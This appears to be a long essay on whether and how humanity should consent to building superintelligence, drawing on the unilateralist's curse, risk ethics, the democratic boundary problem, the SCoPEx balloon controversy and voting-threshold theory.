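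The hardest case for Bostrom and colleagues is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining a vote that also includes outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to know. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also worried that conformity could help powerful groups act together against everyone else, as when mafia bosses keep a cartel going. AI companies that agreed to hide evidence of danger would be conforming in the same way. A consent rule therefore needs an exception for people who reveal such evidence, unless the information would itself help someone cause the catastrophe.

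The 2013 paper offers several reasons why the past may make unilateral action look better than it is. Successes may be easier to remember than failures. Earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to a sensible balance. Or humanity may have been lucky, since all those separate ventures amounted to one large bet on science and innovation that turned out well. The record also can't include a unilateral act that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to write about it. One reader of Hornbein's post objected that unilateral action is good "until it suddenly isn't", and another replied that every age could have said the same. That reply is weaker because earlier inventors could not have killed everyone.

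### Self-interest and shared mistakes

The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013 that self-interest adds two sources of error. An action that is good for the actor may be bad for everyone else, and the actor may also overestimate its own gain. Better information can correct the overestimate, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

The economist Martin Weitzman described a pure case of self-interest in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2013). Cooling the planet with reflective particles is so cheap that one country that felt in peril could do it alone, affecting everyone for better or worse. That country might be entirely right about its own interests, so telling it to examine its reasoning more carefully would achieve little. A rule for selfish actors therefore needs some means of enforcement.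 Weitzman proposed a supermajority vote as the remedy, although Weitzman (2015) warns that the result depends on "very strong assumptions".

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that care only about themselves and finds that even they can prefer a moratorium on superintelligence when they expect more harm from a catastrophe than gain from racing. But each state has to estimate that harm for itself, and the one with the lowest estimate is the last to want to stop. The unilateralist's curse can therefore return even when every state would rather stop than suffer a catastrophe.

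The effect of one actor's refusal depends on whether the others can proceed without it. A single refusal stops a project that needs all five actors, but if any of them can carry it out alone, the chance that somebody takes the project worth −1 falls only from 58% to 50%, because four actors remain who could do so. Similarly, a company that slows down by itself gives the public little protection while the others remain free to go on, though its refusal may still be right and other companies may learn from it.

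Voting does not correct mistakes that everyone shares. If all five actors in the model rely on the same faulty report, they all make the same error, and a majority approves the bad project 16% of the time, just as one person would. Errors are usually only partly shared. If half the variance of each person's error comes from a common source and half is private, at least one of the five misjudges the project 41% of the time, down from 58% when errors are independent, because people who think alike produce fewer outliers. But a majority vote fails 11% of the time, up from 3%.

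A reader of Hornbein's post gave the extreme example of a society where 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. We learn little more from their agreement than from the guru's opinion alone, and if the other 10% reached the opposite view from many separate sources, they may be the better guide. Adding voters cancels out their private errors but not the error they share, so with half the variance shared, even millions of voters would approve the bad project about 8% of the time.

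## What consent can mean for a whole population

The argument for asking the whole public about superintelligence, not just a few people with good judgment, rests on individual rights. Exposing someone to a risk of death without their permission wrongs them, even if they are unharmed and never learn of the risk.

Medicine and research on human subjects give great weight to a person's right to refuse. In 1947 the American judges who tried Nazi doctors for experimenting on prisoners set out the Nuremberg Code, which begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts medical consent with one defence of democracy, that large numbers of voters tend to be right together. A patient is a single layperson, yet can refuse a treatment that many doctors recommend. This authority can't come from the patient's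 medical judgment, and the natural explanation is that the patient's own life and body are at stake.

A right against mere risks is less obvious. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. The right must sometimes give way, because even making toast might burn down a neighbour's flat. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to stop such a right from forbidding ordinary activities: treating a risk as a violation only above some threshold, or letting people infringe the right if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the right may be untenable unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

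Nobody could pay compensation after extinction, so a rights theorist needs a threshold or some other way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Hansson suggests that the right not to be exposed to risk gives way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly fits, since drivers endanger each other and nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. Frontier AI fits badly, because a farmer who has never used a chatbot faces the same risk of extinction as an AI executive but imposes no comparable risk in return. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, insists that people who impose risks have rights too. Developers do have a right to pursue their work, but it is hard to extend that right to imposing a serious chance of killing everyone else.

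### The charge against AI companies

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should not build AI that is general, autonomous, and at least as capable as top humans until they have the scientific understanding and society has the institutions to do it safely. Even then, he argues, the choice should be "made deliberately by humanity as a whole" rather than left to competition among companies and countries. He calls it "deeply wrong" that nearly all of humanity is on the sidelines.

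Häggström's argument for consent goes beyond the risk of extinction. Even if the companies succeed and nobody dies, he expects their plans to "wreak havoc in every sector of the labor market" and transform the rest of society. He therefore sees going ahead without clear democratic consent as "an injustice against all of us".

Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls the companies' conduct "a form of tyranny". It cites Sam Altman's 2016 statement to *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. Altman said an outsider would want to know why OpenAI's leaders got to decide what happened to him, but the company never set up the board.

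The same article predicts that voters would probably end the whole endeavour, but the surveys it cites do not show that. In one of them, by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. About 40% were in neither group, and being concerned about AI in daily life does not mean someone would vote against superintelligence. The rights argument does not depend on the prediction, because a company that puts people's lives at risk without asking wrongs them even if most would have said yes.

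### Why informed consent does not carry over

Informed consent in medicine is an obvious model for asking a population to accept a risk. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes proposals to use it to legitimise the risks of new technology. But Hansson, who defends a right not to be exposed to risk, argued in the same year that informed consent is unsuitable for decisions that affect a group, and gave three reasons.

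One problem with seeking consent from everyone a decision affects is that nobody can say precisely who those people are. A new factory might affect its neighbours, people downwind and customers abroad, with no clear cutoff. This is less of a problem for extinction, which would kill every living person, though small children and people not yet born cannot consent.

Informed consent also gives each person a veto. A patient can refuse an operation, but if everyone could block any project that affects everyone, hardly any such projects would go ahead. If only one person in a million objected to a project, that would still be 8,000 people worldwide, and any one of them could block it. Häggström thinks that technological progress would "grind to a halt" under such a rule. Yet Hansson would not call a weaker rule informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

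Hansson's most important reason is that informed consent asks people to accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they should also help develop the alternatives. Whoever writes the question makes much of the decision by choosing which options to include. For example, a vote on whether to build superintelligence by 2030 or never would offer no suitable option to people who would rather wait 20 years, or to those who, like Aguirre, want powerful AI tools that remain under human control.

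AI companies have tended to make the opposite mistake. Working with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic once asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution of its model Claude, which sets out the principles Claude should follow. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that such exercises ask people how they would adjust the technology and never whether it should exist. Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process for something this transformative would start with whether to build it at all. Both complaints are fair, because people need a hand in shaping the options and the power to reject all of them.

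The philosopher Varelius, whom Häggström cites alongside Hansson, thinks collective informed consent can be made workable. In Varelius's view, people should keep a veto in some cases and otherwise have a say in proportion to what they have at stake. For example, owning land does not entitle someone to keep others off it if the land means nothing to the owner and the others need to use it to survive.

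Varelius's approach is hard to apply to superintelligence because people have vital interests both in launching it and in delaying it. A launch could kill everyone, which gives each person about as strong a ground for a veto as there could be. But a patient dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure has the same ground for vetoing a delay. If both vetoes counted, no choice would be allowed, so the natural way to apply Varelius's idea is to give everyone an equal vote.

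### What can stand in for individual consent

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, raises the same difficulty, because nobody could opt out if sulphates were used to cool the planet. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, distinguishes explicit consent, which people give, from implied consent, which others infer from their behaviour, and hypothetical consent, which people would give under suitable conditions. Wong thinks critics are too quick to call a project undemocratic because people could not decide on it directly. Supporters of participatory democracy naturally want explicit consent, but supporters of representative democracy may accept a decision by elected institutions.

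Companies might claim tacit consent from the people who use their products. Using a chatbot shows that someone accepts its known terms and ordinary flaws, but it shows nothing about people who don't use it and little about whether its users would accept a far more powerful successor. Refusing to use the product also wouldn't protect anyone from extinction. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that you might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Downes, in *When One Affects Many*, summarises Anouk Ruhaak's modern version of this argument, which concerns personal data, as "consent is meaningless without the ability to opt out".

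A more ambitious kind of implied consent is inferred from the risks people already accept. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people each year, or roughly one person in 7,000. By this method, humanity might be said to tolerate a one-in-7,000 chance of extinction each year, since each person's chance of dying would be the same. But drivers accept the danger knowing that their children will probably outlive them and that society will carry on, which extinction would rule out. As Wong notes, the method assumes that experts can measure different risks on one scale and that people's values stay the same across settings. It also lets whoever measures the risks declare what everyone else has agreed to. At most, such comparisons can help set a level of risk below which nobody needs to ask for consent.

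Hypothetical consent avoids the practical problem of asking people. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that contract theories derive moral rules from an agreement among all members of society. If the agreement has to be real, everyone gets a veto, so many theorists ask instead what people would agree to. Doctors reason this way when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, and they are justified because the patient can't answer and waiting might be fatal.

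Most adults can answer a question about superintelligence, so there is much less excuse for guessing what they would say. The guesses also conflict. Bostrom and Häggström, for example, disagree about how much risk people would accept for a longer life. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind. Wong adds that the conditions for the imagined choice have to be acceptable to people with very different ideas of a good life, and it is hard to see how they could be. Hypothetical consent is still useful for people who can't answer, such as future generations, and for judging whether a voting rule is fair.

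Elected governments have a better claim to act for people, because voters chose and can remove them. Wong discusses a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that a decision on geoengineering is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing institution meets that standard for the whole world, and many people live under governments they never chose.

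Voters can plausibly have authorised only so much. Aguirre points out that if humanity lost control to AI, every government, including the American one, would lose control of its own country. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people have only delegated it. By that reasoning, winning an ordinary election does not entitle a government to risk losing power permanently to machines, even on behalf of its own voters.

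Aguirre's plan still relies on governments. He proposes that the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an international agency to enforce a limit on the computing power used for AI. The agency could raise the limit if it judged this safe and advisable. Aguirre also wants "a meaningful global dialogue" before anyone goes further, but he does not say who would decide when people had agreed. Without a vote, diplomats and officials could end up making the choice he reserves for humanity as a whole.

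Voters actually answer the question, unlike people whose consent is tacit or hypothetical. A fair vote also gives each person an equal say and makes the public responsible for the choice. It can therefore justify much that those kinds of consent cannot, but people who vote no have still not consented.

### When 800 million people refuse

Suppose all 8 billion people could vote and 90% approved of building superintelligence. The remaining 800 million, more than the population of Europe, would face a risk of death against their will.

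Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asks when officials may treat a group as having consented although some members refuse. He imagines a barracks in Sparta where the captain proposes to ban lounging in the courtyard. The ban would barely affect the 81% of warriors who like the idea, but the other 19% could not bear the training without their afternoons together. In Athens, 81% of the warriors are close to despair for lack of cultured conversation and long for a courtyard to talk in. The other 19% dislike the plan, but it would only make their walk to the fields slightly longer. Both proposals pass an 80% threshold. Grill thinks the captain could reasonably report consent in Athens but not in Sparta, so consent depends on more than the size of the majority.

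The vote on superintelligence resembles neither case. Its supporters might gain centuries of life, while its opponents might lose the lives they have. The opponents would also share the benefits if all went well, and Grill is inclined to subtract those benefits from their losses. But he recognizes that once officials add up everyone's gains and losses this way, they are doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it no longer matters directly who agreed. Officials could then use Bostrom's estimates of life expectancy to override 800 million explicit refusals.

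Grill also separates group consent from a democratic vote. The patients in a hospital can't authorise an operation on one of them by voting for it. If the right not to be exposed to deadly risk works the same way, a launch with 90% approval is less unfair than one decided by five executives, but it still wrongs the people who said no.

Democracies have not always accepted that conclusion. Elected governments have gone to war and conscripted people who voted against them, knowing that many would die. If conscription is ever legitimate, a collective decision can sometimes justify imposing a deadly risk on people who refuse it. The comparison has limits, since conscription is easiest to defend when the country is already under attack, and many countries exempt conscientious objectors.

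*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) takes a similar view of geoengineering and argues that the need for consent from states and their citizens is not absolute. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, few people would think that a minority should be able to block an attempt to deflect it because the attempt might fail. Superintelligence would be comparable only if refusing to build it were nearly as dangerous as building it. Voters would also have to decide whether such an emergency exists, because a company or government that could declare one by itself could again act alone.

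The 7.2 billion supporters have a grievance as well if the minority can stop them, especially those who are dying. Still, there is a moral difference between endangering people and declining to run a risk that might save them. The best answer is that a supermajority can give a government or an international body the authority to go ahead, without giving it the consent of those who voted no. They can still complain that others have endangered them, and the force of the complaint depends on the size of the risk:

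| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths among the 800 million who voted no |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 800 |
| 1% | 8 million |
| 10% | 80 million |

If 90% of people approve, it is reasonable to ask the minority to live with a one-in-a-million risk, much as people live with other dangers their societies have chosen. If the risk were 10%, the same vote would make the decision less unfair, but it is hard to see how it could make the decision permissible unless waiting were about as dangerous. A larger majority therefore can't make up for weak evidence of safety.

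### Did anyone vote on electricity?

Aaronson's question about who authorised the printing press suggests a more general defence of AI companies, that societies do not vote on new technologies. They have a good reason not to. Early users found out what past inventions were good for, other people could wait and see, and legislatures dealt with many of the harms later. If inventors had needed public approval in advance, voters might have rejected useful things they had never seen working.

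Societies do sometimes vote on technologies, though. Many American towns have voted on adding fluoride to the water, a measure that Grill notes a minority typically resists. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Individuals could not easily opt out in either case, because neighbours share a water supply and would share the fallout from an accident.

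Coal is a better example for the defender. Its smoke killed people who had never agreed to breathe it, and its carbon dioxide has changed the climate even for countries that burned very little. Nobody asked the world's population for consent or gave it a way to opt out. But the first mine owners did not know they were altering the climate, whereas the leaders of AI companies have themselves warned of extinction. Coal is also not an encouraging precedent, because the people who suffer most from the warming had little say in causing it.

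The defender can also use Wong's point about different kinds of consent to reply that the public had a say in railways and power stations even without a referendum, because the legislatures that allowed them were acting for their voters. But this reply fails for superintelligence, as the appeal to Congress did, because no legislature represents everyone in danger.

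## Defining who must consent

No legislature represents everyone whom superintelligence would endanger, so a worldwide vote on it would need a new electorate. Choosing that electorate democratically would require a vote, but someone would first have to decide who could take part, and making that decision democratically would require yet another vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, who named it in 1983, concluded that democracy "cannot be brought to bear on the logically prior matter" of who belongs to the group. Arrhenius quotes this conclusion in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* and considers it too pessimistic.

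The problem also arose in practice in 1998, when people in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland voted on the Good Friday peace agreement, while the British government decided for the people of Great Britain. A unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be sincere democrats and still disagree about who should have voted. Arrhenius points out that the unionist might have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, and that the nationalist would have thought either electorate rigged.

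Arrhenius avoids the need for an earlier vote on who can vote by asking what the vote is for. If democracy is a method, whatever justifies using it also determines who should take part. The case for a vote on superintelligence rests on each person's right not to face a deadly risk without a say, so the electorate should include everyone who would face that risk.

### Affected by a decision or subject to it

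Theorists have given two main answers to the boundary problem. Under the all-affected principle, everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Taken literally, the maxim requires unanimity, but modern defenders ask only that everyone affected have some influence. The all-subjected principle instead gives a say to everyone who must obey the decision, which is closer to how countries draw up electoral rolls.

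The case for basing consent on who is affected is clearest near a border. Arrhenius imagines that the US government plans nuclear tests in the atmosphere and lets Americans vote on which of two sites to use. Fallout from one site would harm only Americans, and fallout from the other would blow into Mexico and harm only Mexicans. Americans choose the second. Although every US citizen could take part in the vote, none of the people the fallout would harm could. A milder, real example is the Barsebäck nuclear power station, which Sweden built across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters could remove the politicians who chose the site, while the Danes, who would arguably have borne most of the harm from a serious accident, could do little more than lobby.

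Defenders of the all-subjected principle base their argument on self-government, which seems to mean that the people who obey the laws also make them. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, summarises a version by Vuko Andrić that rests on the conceptual link between the principle and self-government. But who is subject to a law can be unclear. A Swede who never travels by car still has a legal duty to wear a seat belt in one. Arrhenius argues that, by the same reasoning, everyone in the world is subject to South African law, because South Africa could prosecute anyone who went there and broke it.

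The all-affected principle also tends to take in more and more people. Who is affected depends on which options are considered and which one is chosen, and both depend on who takes part. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the only consistent course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would mean nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

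Other critics deny that having something at stake gives a person a right to decide. In Robert Nozick's well-known example, four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, but none of them should get a vote on it. David Miller, in a paper in Bowman's volume, rejects both principles and favors electorates that promote political equality and solidarity among their members.

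For people now alive, a risk of extinction removes most of these difficulties. A decision that might kill everyone affects everyone even on the narrowest reading, so Goodin's awkward answer is right. Nobody has a private claim to the decision like the woman's claim to decide about her own marriage. The all-subjected principle leads to much the same conclusion in the case Aguirre fears, because if every government lost control to machines, everyone would be subject to the machines. Miller's concern about solidarity remains. Eight billion strangers have less reason than fellow citizens to accept being outvoted, which may be a reason to require more than a bare majority, but not to exclude anyone.

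### Children and people not yet born

About 2.4 billion people, or 30% of humanity, are under 18. They have the most years to lose, and almost none of them can vote. Arrhenius notes that age limits are a rough stand-in for political competence, and that the right limit may vary with the decision. Austria and Brazil let people vote at 16, and a worldwide vote could set the same minimum age.

For younger children, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast extra votes on their behalf. This would count the children, but a parent with a fatal illness might gain from a launch that was too risky for a healthy six-year-old. Alternatively, waiting 18 years to hold the vote would let today's children vote for themselves, but at today's rate about 1.1 billion people would die before then.

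No delay is long enough to let all future people take part, and the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, is hard to apply to them. If a launch kills everyone, a person who would have been born in 2100 will never exist, and it is hard to say who has lost that life. Even a successful launch would change who meets whom and therefore which people are born, so the decision would partly determine who is entitled to a say in it.

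Arrhenius has explored giving future people "guardian angels", representatives who would vote in their interests. According to Bowman, his main finding is that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being, even if we reach it by adding more people. If guardians cast one vote for each of the 10¹⁶ people who could yet live on Earth by Bostrom's conservative estimate, they would outvote the living by more than a million to one.

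The guardians might not be cautious, since any who saw superintelligence as the best protection against other disasters would vote to launch it. Future people could not dismiss a guardian who voted wrongly, so in practice whoever appointed the guardians would control their votes.

Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* examines whether a democracy that simply adds up votes can deal with future generations, and where it must be replaced by one in which voters look for a correct answer. The second kind suits this case better because living voters can try to judge what would be best for everyone, including people born later, without pretending to know how the unborn would vote.

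Existing bodies for future generations mostly give advice. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, created by a 2015 law, can review what public bodies do and recommend changes. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons, but the commissioner can't block anything. Israel went further in 2001 by creating a parliamentary commissioner who could delay bills while preparing an opinion on them, but the Knesset appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary had an ombudsman for future generations who could investigate and go to court, until a 2012 reform folded the post into the general ombudsman's office. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that governments don't tolerate bodies that can slow them down for long.

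In a vote on superintelligence, a guardian for future people would be more useful with the power to demand a second ballot after a fixed delay than with quadrillions of votes on behalf of hypothetical people. People born later can also vote on the question themselves, unless the living impose a permanent ban.

### People whom delay would harm

The old and the sick, who may die waiting for superintelligence, are easier to include because they are alive and can vote, but whether their votes should count for more is disputed. Arrhenius, like Varelius, favours giving people more influence the more a decision affects them, and quotes Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view that power should be "proportional to individual stakes".

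Weighting votes this way is sensible for a bus route. To do it for superintelligence, officials would have to decide how many years it would add to people's lives and how likely it was to kill them, which is what voters have to judge. Giving each person one equal vote avoids this calculation. The opposite weighting, in which elderly people's votes count for less, is no better. Axel Gosseries, whose paper is also in Bowman's volume, finds the arguments for it somewhat plausible at first but sees serious objections to them.

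People who die before a second vote would still have a grievance. If voters refuse and the question comes back ten years later, around 620 million people will have died in the meantime, many of whom had more reason than most to vote yes. Their absence would bias the second vote toward refusal. Setting short expiry dates on refusals would reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

### People without free elections

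China has 17.6% of the world's people, and they can't vote their government out, so their government's consent would be poor evidence of what they think. Excluding them from the count would be worse, because 1.4 billion people would face the risk with no say, and any government that wanted a launch could improve its chances by silencing its own public.

A designer could instead count everyone and treat people who can't answer freely as not having approved. Suppose the rule requires approval from two thirds of humanity. If nobody in China could answer freely, a proposal would need approval from 81% of everyone else. If the same were also true in Russia, Vietnam, Iran and Egypt, it would need 87%. A few more such countries would put approval out of reach, so their rulers could together veto a proposal by refusing to hold free votes.

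Independent pollsters could survey a random sample of people in each country, as long as officials couldn't find out how anyone answered. That would reach many people whose governments would never hold a referendum, but it would hardly work in North Korea. Leaving out North Korea would rarely change the result, since it has only 0.3% of humanity, but its 26 million people would still have no say.

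### Counting people and counting states

The United Nations General Assembly offers one existing way to count consent. Each member state has one vote, and important questions need two thirds of those voting, or 129 states if all 193 vote. By UN population estimates for 2023, the 129 least populous members together have about 703 million people, so they could approve a step that the governments of nine tenths of humanity opposed. The 65 least populous members, which together have about 76 million people, fewer than Germany, could block one.

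Each government could cast one vote per inhabitant. A double majority would require a proposal to pass both this count and a count with one vote per government.

| Rule | Smallest share of humanity that could approve | Who could block |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of UN members | 8.7%, in the 129 smallest states | The 65 smallest states, with 0.9% of humanity |
| Two thirds of humanity, with governments voting for their whole populations | 66.7%, in the 17 largest states | India and China, with 35.4% |
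| Double majority | Two thirds, spread over at least 129 states | Either of the groups above |

A double majority prevents small states from approving a step without the consent of most of humanity, or 17 large states from approving it without the consent of others. However, it also lets either group block the step alone.

The European Union has faced a milder form of this problem. Much of its legislation needs the votes of 55% of member governments, representing 65% of the population, and a blocking group must include at least four states. A worldwide rule could borrow the four-state clause so that India and China could not block alone. It could also lower the number of states required to a simple majority. The smallest blocking group would then be 97 states with 3.4% of humanity, which is still tiny but more than three times the share under the higher requirement.

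Most of the problems with counting by population come from letting each government cast its whole population's votes as a bloc. When the Swiss amend their constitution, citizens vote and officials count the result twice, once nationally and once by canton. If a worldwide vote worked that way and 60% of people in India and China approved, the other 40% would be 14% of humanity and could not block anything alone.

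Some count of states is worth keeping because governments would have to enforce the result and people in small countries may fear that a few large ones will decide everything. But people would bear the risk as individuals, and one vote per state gives someone in Tuvalu nearly 150,000 times the weight of someone in India. The threshold for approval should therefore be higher for the count of people than for the count of states.

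Many people consider even a UN chamber with seats allotted by population wildly unrealistic. Goodin (2010), who discusses the idea in *Global democracy*, replies that within countries, too, broad voting rights came very late in the process of becoming democratic.

### A balloon over Kiruna

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, shows how hard it can be to say who may refuse a project. Harvard scientists designed it to release and study a small amount of the reflective particles that might one day cool the planet. They planned a first balloon flight for June 2021 from the Esrange space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs Esrange, said in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that the flight would test navigation, power and other equipment and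 would release nothing.

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula. According to *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), the Saami Council heard about the flight in February 2021 from another Indigenous organisation, not from the scientists. The council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to Harvard's advisory committee. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objected that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large, and that the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences". It opposed any such research anywhere until there was full global consensus that it was acceptable.

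David Keith, one of the scientists leading the project, replied that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the Swedish government. He said the team had also offered to talk with the council once it raised concerns, but the council declined. Its vice-president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, said that the first test carried limited risks, but that the council opposed any testing of solar geoengineering and "a dialogue would be seen as a negotiation" over how to proceed (Kahn and Levien, 2021, *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*).

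At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight with Harvard's agreement. Harvard's committee had recommended that Swedish society have its say first, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The Saami Council then got more than 30 Indigenous organisations to support a letter asking Harvard to scrap the project.

SCoPEx never flew. The team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and Harvard announced the end of the experiment in March 2024. Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, give no reason, while Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the failure to run field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

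The Swedish Space Corporation was entitled to refuse, since nobody has a right to use its launch site. The Saami Council's claim depends on what was being decided. If the decision was only about flying a balloon with instruments, the all-affected principle gives the Saami little ground for stopping it, because the flight would barely have affected anyone. If the decision was about cooling the planet, it concerned everyone, including Bangladeshis who might want the research because they fear floods, and who weren't asked either. Full global consensus would give each of them a veto too. The council still had a practical reason to object early. *Dimming the midnight sun* describes how Indigenous peoples have learned that consultation often means hearing what others have already decided, and that their best chance of stopping a project comes before anyone has spent much on it.

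The Saami also had a more specific claim under the standard of free, prior and informed consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which Sweden voted for in 2007, calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Those consulted must have the relevant information and be free from pressure. The declaration is not a binding treaty. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, which also protects Indigenous rights, is binding only on states that join it, and Sweden had not ratified it.

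In Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, campaigners claim that the solar geoengineering experiment SCoPEx violated the Saami right to consent. Cooper is more cautious in *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment* because there is no universal standard for applying this right. Some treat it as a duty to consult, which officials can reduce to a formality, and others as a right to share in the decision. Cooper cites as a warning the Storheia wind farm in Norway, which went ahead despite complaints about its effects on reindeer herding. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the wind farm's licence was invalid because it violated the herders' rights, but the turbines kept operating.

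Even a clear right of refusal requires deciding who holds it. The Saami Council is a federation of Saami organisations, but Sweden also has an elected Saami parliament. In Haida Gwaii, off Canada's west coast, one of two Haida band councils approved an ocean fertilisation experiment, but the other did not, and many Haida rejected it. Seeking consent can also lead to approval. Australian scientists tested cloud brightening at the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of an organisation representing the area's traditional owners, and one of its observers took part.

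Free, prior and informed consent protects a people's control of its own territory, after a long history of states taking land without asking. That is a good reason for a veto over a test site or data centre there, but not for one over superintelligence everywhere, because a Saami herder and a shopkeeper in Nairobi would face the same risk of extinction. If every people had a veto, approval would be almost as hard to get as under unanimity. A worldwide vote could still follow the standard's timing by requiring an answer before developers commit the money.

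## Choosing how large the majority must be

After deciding who votes, a designer must choose how many of them have to say yes. With a threshold just above one half, 51% of humanity could expose the other 49% to a risk of extinction, while with a threshold of 99%, a little over 1% could deny everyone else a cure for ageing. Good reasons for choosing a particular threshold depend on whether people are voting on what they want or on what is true. Designers often choose two thirds or three quarters because other institutions use them, which is a weaker reason.

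### What majority rule has in its favour

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets a short list of democratic conditions. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, explain them roughly as follows:

1. The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
2. It treats voters alike, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
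3. It treats the options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
4. It responds to votes. Extra support never hurts an option, and one voter who changes sides is enough to break a tie.

If 100 people split 50 to 50 and then all switched sides, the count would still be 50 to 50, so the result would have to stay the same. But the third condition requires the result to reverse when everyone switches, so it must be a tie. Under the fourth condition, yes then wins if one voter moves to yes, and further support can't undo that.

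A supermajority rule breaks the third condition. If the threshold is two thirds and 60 of 100 people vote yes, the proposal fails. If everyone switched sides, 40 would vote yes and it would fail again. Goodin and List recall the political theorist Brian Barry's complaint that supporters of the status quo couldn't have won the required majority either.

Goodin and List put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a rule to favour one option. Criminal courts can meet it because most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A consent rule for superintelligence can meet it too, because humanity could reconsider a refusal but could not undo its own extinction. That justifies a rule that favours refusal, but it doesn't determine how large a majority consent should require.

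### The price of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested a way to choose the number in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which proposals would come up. If *k* people out of a group must agree before it acts, that person faces two costs:

- *E*(*k*), the expected harm from decisions that others impose. It falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision that they consider harmful.
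- *D*(*k*), the cost of reaching agreement. It rises with *k*, and most steeply near unanimity, where every holdout can demand a price.

The best rule is the one that makes *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*) as small as possible, and there is no general reason for that to be 51%. For example, a club might let its treasurer buy stationery without a vote but require nearly every member to approve a loan that could bankrupt them all. A step that might kill everyone makes *E* very large, which is a reason to set a high threshold. But *D* would matter too, because a large country whose votes were essential could demand money or territory in exchange for them.

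This sum leaves out the harm of failing to act. Goodin and List quote the political scientist Douglas Rae, who challenged readers to find a way to postpone a decision on abortion and then explain it to a pregnant woman. Someone with a fatal illness could pose a similar challenge about postponing superintelligence.

A simple formula can take account of both harms. Let *h* be the harm to each person who votes no and has to face the risk anyway, and *g* the harm to each person who votes yes and has to go without the benefit. If a share *s* of voters says yes, approval does (1 − *s*) × *h* of harm per voter and refusal does *s* × *g*. Approval is therefore less harmful when

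*s* > *h* / (*h* + *g*)

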